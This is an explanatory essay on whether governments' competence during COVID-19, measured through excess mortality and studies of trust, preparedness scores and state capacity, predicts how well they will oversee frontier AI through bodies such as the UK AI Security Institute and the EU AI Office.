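# Government competence during COVID-19 as a guide to governing AI

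## What is being compared, and why use the pandemic?

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do, such as collecting a tax or running a vaccination clinic. The COVID-19 pandemic strained that ability almost everywhere within a few months. The first known cases appeared in Wuhan, China, in December 2019, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic in March 2020. By the end of 2023, about 22 million more people had died worldwide than expected from earlier trends, according to WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026). Some countries had hardly any extra deaths, while others of similar wealth had many.

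Since 2023, several governments have taken on another unfamiliar job, overseeing advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The case for comparing this work with the pandemic response rests on the hope that a state that coped well with one fast-moving technical problem will cope well with another.

### State capacity and the things that resemble it

State capacity varies between functions as well as between countries, according to the Economics Observatory, a British website where academic economists write for the public. The same government may run good schools and slow courts. Capacity also changes over time. Britain's score on the World Bank's Government Effectiveness measure, which draws on perceptions of public services, the civil service and policy-making, has dropped by 0.65 since 2005, on a scale from about −2.5 to 2.5. Anyone using a government's record in 2020 to predict how it would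 govern AI in 2026 has to allow for differences between functions and for change over time. A good testing programme was the work of one part of a state, and the people who ran it may have left since.

Good results can also come from things other than capacity, such as policy choice. A government that orders two weeks' quarantine for travellers shows capacity if it then telephones each of them daily, and a lack of capacity if it loses their forms. But if a government lets everybody in because it thinks quarantine is not worthwhile, the deaths that follow are evidence about its judgement, and only weak evidence about whether it could have run a quarantine.

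Luck mattered a good deal, especially early on. South Korea's first large outbreak spread through Shincheonji, a religious group with many young members, and only 4.5% of the country's early cases were in people over 80. Italy's outbreak hit one of the world's oldest populations, in which 23.3% of people were over 65 and daily contact between generations was common. *Demographic science aids in understanding the spread and fatality rates of COVID-19*, published during these outbreaks, put deaths at 1.6% of confirmed cases in South Korea and 10.6% in Italy. It attributed South Korea's low toll to the ages of the first people infected, together with early detection and treatment. A single national figure therefore combines the effects of early detection, which is a mark of a capable state, with those of the ages of the people who happened to catch the virus first, which is a matter of luck.

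Geography also matters, because an island can close its borders more easily than a country whose workers commute across a land border. In *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) list population density, age structure, cultural practices and the variants in circulation among the many factors that shaped national death rates. They conclude that a country's place in a ranking rarely shows how well it dealt with the pandemic.

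### Counting deaths

The number of COVID-19 deaths each country reported is a poor measure of its performance, because a state could appear to do better by failing to test. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, point out that health systems generally did not record COVID-19 as a cause of death without a positive test, so places that tested little missed many deaths. Countries also used different definitions, and politics appears to have distorted the figures in some places.

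Researchers therefore prefer excess mortality, which is deaths from all causes minus the deaths expected without the pandemic. If a country expects 100 deaths and 140 people die, the excess is 40. Dividing the excess by the expected number gives a percentage called the P-score, here 40%. Excess mortality includes COVID-19 deaths that no doctor diagnosed and deaths among patients whom overwhelmed hospitals could not treat. It also falls when the response to the pandemic saves lives in other ways, for instance by suppressing influenza. For 2020 to 2023, WHO estimates 22.1 million excess deaths, compared with 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths.

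The measure's weak point is that expected deaths must be estimated, because nobody can observe how many people would have died without the virus. Suppose a country with an ageing population recorded 96,000 deaths in 2015, then 98,000, 100,000, 102,000 and 104,000 in the next four years, and 112,000 in 2020. Measured against the five-year average of 100,000, the excess is 12,000 and the P-score is 12%. But deaths were already rising by 2,000 a year, so a reasonable forecast for 2020 was 106,000. Against that baseline, the excess is 6,000 and the P-score is 5.7%. Our World in Data's *Excess mortality during the Coronavirus pandemic (COVID-19)* originally used five-year averages but switched to a projected trend for this reason.

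Real estimates have moved by comparable amounts. Msemburi and colleagues first put Germany's excess for 2020 and 2021 at 195,000 deaths. They lowered this to 122,000 after finding that an adjustment to the figures for earlier years had distorted the trend and made expected deaths too low. Sweden's figure rose from 11,300 to 13,400. Shifts of this size can reorder countries in the middle of a ranking, but they are too small to make a very bad result look like a very good one. In Peru, for example, deaths over those two years were nearly double the expected number.

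Missing data also make countries hard to compare. Only 100 countries, about half the world's, had monthly national figures for deaths from all causes, and in WHO's Africa region only 6 of 47 did. Where there were no usable figures, the WHO team predicted deaths with a statistical model whose inputs included the rate of positive tests, the strictness of containment measures and whether the country had a high income. If a study of state capacity finds that richer states did better, and its sample includes these predicted deaths, part of the finding may come from the model's use of income as an input. Comparisons are safest among countries with reliable death counts, but that leaves out many of the weakest states. In 2026, WHO reported that still only one third of countries met its standards for high-quality mortality data.

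### Why age matters so much

The infection-fatality ratio (IFR) is the share of infected people who die. To estimate it, researchers need to know how many people caught the virus, including those who never took a test, so they use surveys that look for antibodies in blood samples. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022) matched such surveys to estimated COVID-19 deaths nine days later, the typical delay between developing antibodies and dying. Before vaccines, the estimated IFR was 0.057% at age 30, 1.0% at 60 and 20.3% at 90.

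Two equally competent governments could therefore allow the same number of infections and have very different death tolls. In the 39 countries that supplied survey data, age structure accounted for 74% of the variation in IFR (on a logit scale, a standard transformation for proportions). In July 2020, for example, Japan's estimated IFR was 1.75%, about twice Peru's 0.84%, but adjusting both countries to the world's age distribution made Peru's rate higher, at 0.91% compared with 0.54% for Japan.

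The P-score deals with part of the problem. Iran and Germany each had about 83 million people in 2019, but almost 2.5 times as many people died in Germany that year, mainly because Germans are older. Msemburi and colleagues imagine 100,000 excess deaths in each country. The tolls per head would be about the same, but Iran's P-score would be about 2.5 times Germany's because Iran's expected deaths were far lower. Our World in Data cautions that countries with older populations still tend to have higher P-scores by default.

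A better method is to apply a country's excess death rate at each age to a standard population, as if every country had the same mix of young and old. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* does this with a standard European age distribution. The method needs deaths broken down by age, so the study's adjusted comparison leaves out Japan, Taiwan, Brazil and other countries for which it lacked this data. The breakdown is useful because excess death rates can differ greatly by age. In Australia, cumulative excess deaths came to 31 per 100,000 people aged 15 to 64 and 2,813 per 100,000 aged 85 or over, according to *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024*.

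### Infections, vaccines and money

A population's death rate from the virus is the share of people infected multiplied by the infection fatality rate (IFR). If 20% of a population catches the virus and 0.5% of those people die, the toll is 100 deaths per 100,000 people. Governments could act on both. Border controls and contact tracing reduced infections, while better treatment and protection for care homes reduced the IFR. The median IFR across countries fell by a third between April 2020 and January 2021, probably because doctors had learned to treat the disease better.

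The number of infections would be a good measure of containment, but it isn't known. Confirmed cases and reported deaths both depend on how much a country tests, and antibody surveys are patchy.

Vaccination speed, usually the share of people vaccinated by a given date, is closer to a measure of what officials do, since they have to buy the doses, distribute them and persuade people to turn up. It also depends on a country's wealth and its citizens' willingness to be vaccinated. Economic loss is harder to interpret. Like excess mortality, it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the pandemic, and a country that lives on tourism was going to lose income however good its ministries were. These measures can also conflict, because a government may knowingly accept more infections to keep businesses open. Excess mortality, adjusted for age where the data allow, is the least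 bad single measure of how a country fared, but it reflects the country's whole experience, of which the government's competence is one part.

### Frontier AI and the bodies that watch it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate a computer, unlike a system built for one job, such as reading X-rays. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) acknowledged that the term "frontier AI" is contested and used it to mean the cutting edge of the technology. That edge moves quickly. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. An ability that only a few companies can offer may therefore become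 widely available within months.

AI oversight is what a state does to learn what AI systems can do, judge their risks, and make developers and users limit those risks. Three public bodies do much of this work in Britain, the United States and the European Union.

- The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the UK's science department, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It examines frontier models before their developers release them, a practice known as pre-deployment testing, but it depends on the companies' goodwill for access, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, explain.
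- The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small division of the US Commerce Department that assesses the safety of new AI models. It was called CAISI until 2026, and the US AI Safety Institute before that. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).
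- The EU AI Office belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Its enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports.

### Why look to COVID-19?

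Governments seldom face the same emergency at the same time. An earthquake strikes one country, and a banking crisis may leave half the world unaffected. But COVID-19 reached nearly every country within months, and WHO has since estimated a death toll for all 194 of its member states. The pandemic provides an unusually large set of comparable cases for studying what makes a government competent in an emergency.

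The pandemic also interests people who study AI policy because it resembled, in some ways, the problem they expect from AI. It moved faster than legislatures usually do, ministers needed specialists to follow it, and no country could deal with it entirely within its own borders. In 2023 the UK government similarly described AI as a field of fast and unpredictable progress with inherently global risks, and concluded that governments needed their own technical expertise.

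A resemblance between two problems does not show that the same governments will be good at both. Whether they will be depends on which features of government went with better pandemic results, after allowing for geography, luck and the age of the population, and on how well competence at one task predicts competence at another. There is reason to doubt that it predicts well, because a government's capacity varies between functions. A state that vaccinated its people quickly has shown that it can buy and distribute a product, but it may still have nobody who can tell whether an AI model is dangerous.

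The evidence also has a gap that better pandemic data cannot close. Researchers could test theories about trust or expertise against COVID-19 deaths, even though deaths were hard to count. Nobody has yet measured success at governing AI in that way. AISI's evaluations do not provide such a measure, because the UK government set them up to improve understanding of a model. They have no pass mark and do not declare any system safe. A country that has had no AI disaster may have overseen the technology well, been lucky, or been protected by a regulator on another continent.

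At the end of 2026, researchers can compare governments mostly on their inputs: staff, budgets, legal powers and access to AI models. Before 2020, they could compare pandemic preparedness in much the same way, but the Economics Observatory notes that many countries' performance in the pandemic did not match their preparedness scores.

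## Which features of government went with better COVID-19 results?

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022, *Lancet*) compares countries' pandemic results with measures of their governments. It covers 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. Infections per head and the share of infected people who died (the IFR) are analyzed separately, because preventing infections is different from keeping infected people alive.

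### A study of 177 countries

In the first of the study's three stages, the researchers adjusted for conditions that governments mostly could not change in the short run. They used regression, a method that estimates how an outcome changes as other quantities change, to work out what each country's infection rate would have been under average world conditions. They adjusted infection rates for season, income per head, population density, the share of people living below 100 metres in altitude, and the number of local bat species that host related coronaviruses (a rough proxy for earlier exposure). They adjusted the IFR for age, and then for income, body weight, smoking, air pollution and a few other risks.

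Age accounted for 46.7% of the variation between countries in the infection-fatality rate (IFR). No factor on the list accounted for nearly as much of the variation in infections. Altitude accounted for 5.4%, income for 4.2% and season for 2.1%, so governments could have made a large difference to infections.

In the second stage, the team compared these adjusted rates with 28 indicators that policy might influence. The indicators included pandemic preparedness scores, health spending, hospital beds, the World Bank's Government Effectiveness measure, corruption, democracy, populism, income inequality, and trust in government, science and other people. Many of the indicators are correlated and some are missing data, so the team tested each one separately.

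Researchers usually call an association significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that an association at least that strong would turn up less than 5% of the time if the two things were unrelated. With 28 tests, that threshold would produce 1.4 false positives on average if none of the indicators were related to the results. The team therefore divided 0.05 by 28 and required a p-value below 0.0018.

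Fewer people caught the virus in countries with more trust in government, more trust between people (the share who agree that most people can be trusted) and less corruption. None of the three went with a lower infection-fatality rate (IFR). Preparedness scores, government effectiveness, state fragility, democracy, populism, inequality and trust in science were not significantly associated with either outcome. More health-care capacity did not go with better results either. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all had low scores for preparedness and health care, but they also had low adjusted infection rates and IFRs.

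Bollyky and colleagues calculated how much lower global infections would have been if every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, which is at about the 75th percentile. If trust reduces infections, Danish levels of trust in government would have cut them by 12.9% (uncertainty interval 5.7% to 17.8%), and Danish levels of trust between people would have cut them by 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%).

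The last stage was a search for ways trust and corruption might affect infections. Among upper-middle-income and high-income countries, where vaccines were easier to get, both kinds of trust and low corruption went with higher vaccination rates. Low corruption also went with a bigger drop in movement, as recorded by smartphones. But vaccination cannot fully explain the association between trust and infections, which was already present in the first ten months of the pandemic, before vaccines were available.

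### Reasons for caution

The study left 60.6% of the variation in infections unexplained, even after including trust between people, which accounted for 16.5%, and trust in government, which accounted for 7.4%. Without the two kinds of trust, about 84% would have been unexplained. The explained share may also be too high, because the calculation assumes that the two kinds of trust are independent of each other and of everything else in the model, which is unlikely.

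The infection figures were estimates that the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington had modelled from deaths, hospital counts, reported cases and antibody surveys. For Afghanistan, the estimate was 988 infections per 1,000 people, with an interval from 507 to 1,111. The upper figure can exceed 1,000 because it counts reinfections. The team repeated its analysis using only places with antibody surveys and ran several other checks, and the association with trust held in nearly all of them.

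The trust surveys date from 2017 to 2021, so people in some countries answered after the pandemic had begun. They might have trusted their government more because it had kept infections low, in which case part of the association would reflect the effect of infections on trust.

Countries where people trusted each other before the pandemic also tend to have less corruption and less inequality, and a study that tests one indicator at a time cannot separate their effects. The 40.3% figure therefore can't be used to predict what a campaign to raise trust would achieve. Bollyky and colleagues say they did not design the study to identify causes.

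The null results call for the same caution. A significance threshold of 0.0018 guards well against false alarms but misses some real associations of moderate size. Government effectiveness did not meet that threshold, but this does not prove that it made no difference, and other studies have since found that it went with fewer deaths.

### The dispute over the GHS Index

The most debated indicator is the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which scores each country's pandemic preparedness out of 100. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (a non-profit organisation in Washington), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit first published it in October 2019, a few weeks before the first known cases in Wuhan, and ranked the United States first. The index has six categories: prevention, detection, response, health system, compliance with international norms, and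 "risk environment", which covers political, social and economic conditions such as the effectiveness of government.

In early tests, countries that scored higher on the Global Health Security index, a measure of preparedness, tended to have more COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, which followed deaths up to July 2020, found a correlation of 0.31 between index scores and deaths, on a scale from −1 to 1. If preparedness saves lives, that correlation should be negative. For scores on the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment run by WHO, the correlation was 0.37. By 2022, most published tests had concluded that the index failed its first real trial, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

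The results depended partly on when researchers looked. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, tracked the major EU countries and the UK. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher preparedness scores tended to have higher COVID-19 death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates. The scores had hardly had time to change, but the virus had spread to other countries.

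Differences in testing and age also made the index look like a worse predictor, because well-prepared countries tend to test more, and so count more of their COVID-19 deaths, and to have older populations. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both in 183 countries. They took IHME's estimates of each country's excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, and divided them by the number of deaths the country would have had if its people had died of COVID-19 at the same rate as Americans of the same age. A young country that would have lost 10,000 people at American rates but had 20,000 excess deaths would have a ratio of 2, even if its deaths per head were low.

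Before the age adjustment, the correlation between GHS scores and excess deaths was 0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero. After it, the correlation was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, though this accounts for only about 15% of the variation between countries. When the team also adjusted for income, the ratio was 0.21 lower for each extra five points on the index.

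This result is less secure than it looks. Because the team ran 57 tests, it set a significance threshold of 0.0009, but the p-value for the overall score after adjusting for income was 0.0015, above that threshold. However, the confidence interval, which the team also adjusted for the number of tests, excludes zero. Three of the eight authors worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

More seriously, the finding depends on whose death estimates one uses. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced IHME's figures with those of WHO or *The Economist*, the association disappeared. In countries scoring below 40 on the index, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times WHO's. If WHO's lower figures are right, poorly prepared countries suffered much less than IHME estimates, and the index predicted little. Ledesma and colleagues favour IHME because the other two models seem to rely more on reported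 deaths, which poor countries undercount. A post-mortem study in Zambia found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official figures. Their argument is fair, but most of the countries concerned do not register deaths reliably, so nobody can check which model is closer.

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by leaving those countries out. It covers only the 59 countries that had complete monthly death counts from 2015 to 2024 and a GHS score, and measures excess mortality against each country's trend from 2015 to 2019. Across all 59 countries, higher GHS scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the association was weak from 2022.

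Jang and colleagues then split the countries into advanced and emerging economies, using the International Monetary Fund's classification, and in most years the association was no longer significant in either group. Advanced economies scored 57.9 on average and emerging ones 47.4, and emerging economies also had more excess deaths in the first two years. Plotting the two groups together therefore produces a downward slope, even if the score doesn't predict which advanced economies will do better than others. They conclude that the index mostly reflects a country's general level of development and the institutions that come with it.

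That reading seems reasonable, but splitting a sample of 59 leaves two small groups, in which a modest association is hard to detect. The study also did not adjust for age, which would tend to make the richer countries with older populations look worse than they were.

### Islands

Including islands in the comparison makes the GHS Index look like a worse guide to COVID-19 results than it was for most of the world. Many islands, especially small Pacific states, score poorly on the index but had few excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Among places that are not islands, higher scores went with clearly lower age-adjusted excess mortality in those two years, while among islands the two were not associated.

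The figures in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (2025) average about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people across 48 islands, after adjusting for age, and about 193 across the other jurisdictions. An island that can keep the virus out needs fewer laboratories and hospital beds. The GHS Index gives no credit for this ability. Instead, it awards points to countries that had not restricted trade or travel because of disease, and Ledesma and colleagues found that this part of the score had no relation to deaths.

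An island's government still has to decide to close the border and be able to run quarantine for the people it lets in. But an equally competent government with long land borders might never have had the option of closing them, so New Zealand's competence is better judged against other islands than against Belgium.

### Measuring the state itself

Preparedness scores describe plans and facilities for an epidemic. Other researchers have tested broader measures of the state and found results more favourable to state capacity than the *Lancet* study's.

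*COVID-19 and the state* (Gisselquist and Vaccaro, 2021), a working paper from UNU-WIDER, the United Nations University's development economics institute, compares measures of state capacity, authority and legitimacy with reported COVID-19 cases and deaths up to 15 November 2020. Capacity is the ability to provide basic public services, authority is the ability to keep order within the state's borders, and legitimacy is the population's consent to be governed.

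In a comparison of 96 countries that controlled for income, testing, age, population density and region, countries with higher capacity had fewer reported deaths per head. The estimate implies that a country 0.1 higher on the capacity scale, which runs from 0 to 1, would have had about 42% fewer reported deaths per head than an otherwise similar country. A second measure of capacity gave about 38%. Without the controls, higher capacity was associated with more reported deaths per head (a correlation of 0.53), but high-capacity countries also tended to test more (a correlation of 0.79), had older populations and were concentrated in regions that the first wave hit hard. Authority had a weaker and less consistent association with deaths, and legitimacy had none.

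An association that changes sign when controls are added deserves some suspicion, because it depends on having chosen the right controls. Testing belongs in the model because it affects how many deaths a country reports. But a good testing programme is also one way a capable state saves lives, and controlling for testing removes that benefit from the estimate. The analysis also had to use reported deaths, because most developing countries had no excess mortality figures at the time.

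The paper also shows that low-capacity states generally closed their schools sooner than high-capacity ones. Papua New Guinea shut its schools more than three weeks before its fifth confirmed case, while Singapore shut its schools more than two months after its fifth. Gisselquist and Vaccaro suggest that weaker states may have acted early because they knew they could not cope with a large outbreak, or because the virus reached them later and they could copy others. The speed of a government's orders would therefore be a bad measure of its competence. It would also miss whether anybody carried the orders out, which the available data on government responses do not record.

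Comparing regions within one country avoids some of these problems, because the regions share a national government and a system for counting deaths. *State Capacity and COVID-19 Responses* (Auerbach, Lerner and Ridge, 2024) compares the 50 US states. Some states with similar politics had very different results. From April to December 2020, deaths were 13.8% above normal in Mississippi and 4.6% above normal in West Virginia, both conservative and largely rural. In the wealthier and more liberal north-east, the figures were 13.1% for New York and 2.5% for Massachusetts.

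The study estimated each state's capacity from 14 indicators, including infant mortality, literacy, poverty, crime and corruption convictions. Every state government, whatever its ideology, was assumed to want less murder and more literacy, so success at these goals should reflect ability rather than preference. Massachusetts ranked 5th, West Virginia 24th, New York 26th and Mississippi 50th. States with higher capacity had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and had vaccinated more of their people by 1 April 2021. After adjustment for capacity, having a Republican governor made no significant difference to either outcome.

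They also counted how many of five restrictions each state had imposed, such as stay-at-home orders and school closures. Across all states, the number of restrictions was not significantly associated with excess deaths. More restrictions appeared to help only in states with high capacity, perhaps because weaker states could not enforce their own orders. The evidence for this difference is thin, since the p-value was 0.07 and the 50 states had mostly adopted the same measures.

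A more basic doubt is whether the capacity score mainly measures government. Its most heavily weighted indicators are innumeracy, the murder rate, illiteracy and poverty. The indicator closest to ordinary administration, a state's operating ratio (a measure of its budget), has little weight. A state where many people are poor and badly educated would probably have had more COVID-19 deaths under any government. Auerbach and colleagues report that their results hold after controlling for state wealth and an official index of social vulnerability. Those controls help, but they do not fully separate the effects of weak government from those of deprivation.

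### Taiwan, Vietnam and the choice of outcome

A country's standing can depend heavily on which outcome researchers choose. In the *Lancet* study, Taiwan and Vietnam did well at preventing infections but had high IFRs, even after the adjustments for age and other risks. Georgia and Qatar had many infections but low IFRs. Iceland and Singapore did well on both measures, while Peru, Bolivia and India did badly on both.

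A country's death rate is its infection rate multiplied by its IFR, so a large difference in infections can outweigh a difference in IFR. If 1% of people in one country catch the virus and 1.5% of those die, the country loses 15 people per 100,000. If 40% of people in another country catch it and 0.3% of those die, that country loses 120 per 100,000. The first country's IFR is five times as high, but its death rate is one-eighth of the second's. Most people would prefer to live in the first country, and it would be odd to call its government less competent.

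A high IFR with few infections is also hard to interpret. It could mean that hospitals treated patients badly, or equally that the virus got into a few hospitals or care homes and hardly anywhere else. The age adjustment cannot account for the second possibility because it uses the age of a country's whole population, not the ages of the people infected, which made South Korea's early outbreak look so mild. When infections are few, a small error in counting them can also change the ratio a great deal.

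Vietnam had fewer cases and deaths up to November 2020 than Gisselquist and Vaccaro's models predicted, so something their measures of the state do not capture probably helped. Taiwan kept its early numbers low without strict stay-at-home orders. However, it is not in the GHS Index, so one of the pandemic's best-known successes is missing from the debate over whether the index predicts success.

### What survives across the studies

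The studies cover different places, periods and outcomes, so agreement between them is worth more than any single coefficient.

| Study | Places and outcome | Preparedness score | General capacity of the state | Trust or legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bollyky and colleagues | 177 countries; infections and IFR to September 2021 | No association | No significant association, but less corruption went with fewer infections | More trust went with fewer infections |
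| Ledesma and colleagues | 183 countries; age-adjusted excess deaths, 2020–21 | Fewer deaths, but only with IHME's estimates | Fewer deaths | Mixed |
| Jang and colleagues | 59 countries; excess deaths, 2020–24 | Fewer deaths in 2020–21, but mostly not within income groups | Fewer deaths in 2021 (risk environment category) | Not tested separately |
| Gisselquist and Vaccaro | 96 countries; reported cases and deaths to November 2020 | Not tested | Fewer cases and deaths, after controls | No association |
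| Auerbach and colleagues | 50 US states; excess deaths in 2020 and early vaccination | Not tested | Fewer deaths, faster vaccination | Not the main test |

The best-supported finding is that the general quality of government predicted deaths better than preparations for a pandemic did. Ledesma and colleagues found that the GHS Index's indicator of government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with age-adjusted excess deaths, compared with −0.12 for having practised emergency plans and −0.03 for emergency response operations. Risk environment, the category that includes government effectiveness, was the only one whose association remained when death estimates from WHO and *The Economist* were used instead. It also contributed most to the predictions of Jang and colleagues, who used counted deaths.

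The *Lancet* study's null result for government effectiveness conflicts with this. Both that study and Ledesma and colleagues relied on IHME for death estimates, so the difference must have another source, possibly the choice of outcome. An effective government might prevent many of the indirect deaths that excess mortality includes without doing much to reduce infections. Jang and colleagues found that in 2020 and 2021, deaths other than reported COVID-19 deaths were about 10% above the expected level in emerging economies but close to it in advanced economies. Some of the extra deaths were surely undiagnosed COVID-19 deaths, so this finding only partly supports the explanation.

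The evidence on trust is narrower and rests largely on the *Lancet* study, which found its clearest association with trust between people, which governments don't directly control. Ledesma and colleagues found that public confidence in government went with fewer deaths, although the p-value of 0.0010 just missed their threshold for significance. They also found that trust in medical advice made no difference once they adjusted for income. Gisselquist and Vaccaro found no association for legitimacy, which one of their two measures defines partly as confidence in government. The evidence on low corruption is similarly narrow, since the *Lancet* study found a significant association but the other studies did little direct testing.

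All of these findings partly reflect wealth. Rich countries tend to have effective governments, low corruption and good hospitals, and adjusting for income only partly separates their effects. The safest conclusion is that well-governed places tended to lose fewer people than badly governed ones, but that the statistics are much less useful for explaining why one rich country did better than another. The United States had the highest GHS score in the world, but it came 41st when Ledesma and colleagues ranked 57 high-income countries from lowest to highest age-adjusted excess mortality.

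The evidence is even weaker for particular parts of a government. Openness with surveillance data had a correlation of −0.31 with excess deaths, but the association was no longer significant after adjusting for income. The correlation for the epidemiology workforce was only −0.11. These indicators come from public documents, which may record that a country has a data system or trained epidemiologists without showing whether ministers used either.

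## What must a state do to oversee AI, and how like a pandemic is it?

Pandemic response and AI oversight both involve six tasks: noticing a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, acting, getting people outside government to cooperate, and correcting mistakes. A state can do several of these well and still fail overall. For example, data and trained staff are useful to a government only if somebody interprets the data and a minister acts on the result.

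### The six tasks

*COVID-19 and public-sector capacity* (Mazzucato and Kattel, 2020) compares governments' responses in the first months of the pandemic. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, looks at how governments used their early warnings. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes how regulators choose which AI models to watch.

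| Task | In the pandemic | In AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a problem | The epidemic in China gave Western governments at least a month's warning, according to Krakovna | Regulators can track chips and energy to see which companies are training very large models, according to Caputo |
| Understand it | Scientists had to establish that people without symptoms could pass on the virus | Testers have to establish whether a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack |
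| Decide | Britain put off a lockdown against the Alpha variant for fear of "cancelling Christmas", in Krakovna's account | The European Commission has to decide whether a model poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra legal duties |
| Act | Vietnam closed its borders early and promoted the development of cheap test kits, as Mazzucato and Kattel describe | The Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market |
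| Secure cooperation | South Korea published live data on mask stocks, which start-ups used to help people find masks | AISI relies on companies' goodwill to test their models before release |
| Correct mistakes | South Korea rewrote its pandemic laws after an earlier coronavirus outbreak | The Commission has to update its criteria for systemic risk as the technology changes |

In early 2020, many governments noticed the problem in time but failed to decide and act. Krakovna points out that most Western countries did not use their month of warning to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity, although both would have been cheap. AI oversight could fail at the same point. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A regulator can use that threshold to spot very large models, but someone still has to find out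 what they can do and choose a response.

It is also less clear who should decide that an AI incident has become an international emergency. WHO declared the pandemic, but AI has no obvious equivalent to WHO. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, by a specialist in humanitarian emergencies, treats the question as open.

Official reviews of the pandemic have taken years. The UK Government replied to the second report of Britain's COVID-19 inquiry in March 2026, six years after the first lockdown. AI regulators cannot wait that long, because the models they oversee change within months. The NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned (2026) concluded that independent reviews of pandemic rules would help future governments change course. For AI, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends that public bodies review their rules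 at fixed intervals, such as every three or six months.

### How the two jobs differ

AI oversight is easier than pandemic control because a regulator can deal directly with the handful of firms that build frontier AI, whereas pandemic measures required millions of people to change their daily habits. This advantage is limited, partly because the public cooperated more than officials had feared. Sammy Martin (2020), in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or future), recalls that behavioural scientists advising the UK government were nearly certain people would not obey a strict lockdown well enough. A lockdown could also work even if some households broke the rules, whereas a single frontier developer's refusal to cooperate could make a large difference.

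The number of firms may also grow. Caputo argues that EU regulators have implicitly relied on having only a few leading companies to watch, and that this would stop working if more companies could reach the frontier. He wrote in early 2025, when companies seemed to be gaining less from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, but that slowdown has not lasted. Even so, anyone can already download open-weight models that are only months behind the frontier, and no regulator has a list of the people who use them.

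Health ministries published death counts every day, which helped people respond without a coordinated plan. A disease's reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 1.5, 1,000 new cases lead to about 7,600 new cases in the fifth round of infection. If R is 0.7, they lead to about 170. Martin noticed that R stayed close to 1 in places without a coordinated response, such as the United States. He attributes this to people staying at home when cases rose and going out again when they fell. This behavior kept the epidemic from growing out of control, but it depended on frequent news of how bad the epidemic was.

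AI has no comparable daily figure, and much of the concern is about harms that have not yet happened. Governments face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may end up with badly designed rules, but if they wait for better evidence, they may leave people exposed. AI is already being used for scams and fraud, but data on how common they are remain limited. AI harms are also hard to classify. A laboratory test can show whether a patient has COVID-19, but a single AI incident can fall into more than one category. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) gives the example of a cyberattack that goes on to weaken safety measures in biology.

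These problems make AI oversight harder. As a partial remedy, Xavier proposes agreeing in advance on triggers, such as a model showing a certain ability or a certain pattern of incidents, that would automatically start tighter access controls or an independent review. AI regulators also have an advantage over health ministries, which faced a virus that nobody could examine before it infected people. Testers can examine a model before its release, and the developer can hold it back.

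Unlike a virus, AI companies make profits and employ lobbyists, so attempts to restrict them meet organised opposition. The private incentives to take precautions also differ. A commenter on Martin's essay observed that staying at home in 2020 protected the person who did it as well as everyone else. An AI company that delays a model for more testing bears most of the cost, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Profits do give governments some leverage, because a government can fine a company or shut it out of a market. But a government that hopes to attract AI investment may be reluctant to do either, so on balance these differences make AI harder to oversee.

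Border controls are less useful against software than against travellers. Islands that closed their borders early had few COVID-19 deaths, but an AI model can cross a border as a download, and copying it costs almost nothing. The chips used to train frontier models are physical goods, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Such controls can slow the development of new models but don't affect models that people have already downloaded, and only countries with some control over the chip supply can impose them.

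For most states, the main AI firms are also foreign. In 2020 every government had authority over its own schools, hospitals and borders, so even a small country could run most of its own response. It could also copy other countries, and Mazzucato and Kattel describe how Eastern European governments quickly took up border closures and mask rules that had worked in Asia. A small country can copy the EU's AI rules just as easily, but it has little power to make an American or Chinese developer hand over a model for testing. This hardly matters to the United States or China, and the EU's large market gives it some influence, but for most other countries it is probably the most serious difference between overseeing AI and managing a pandemic.

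### Is competence general?

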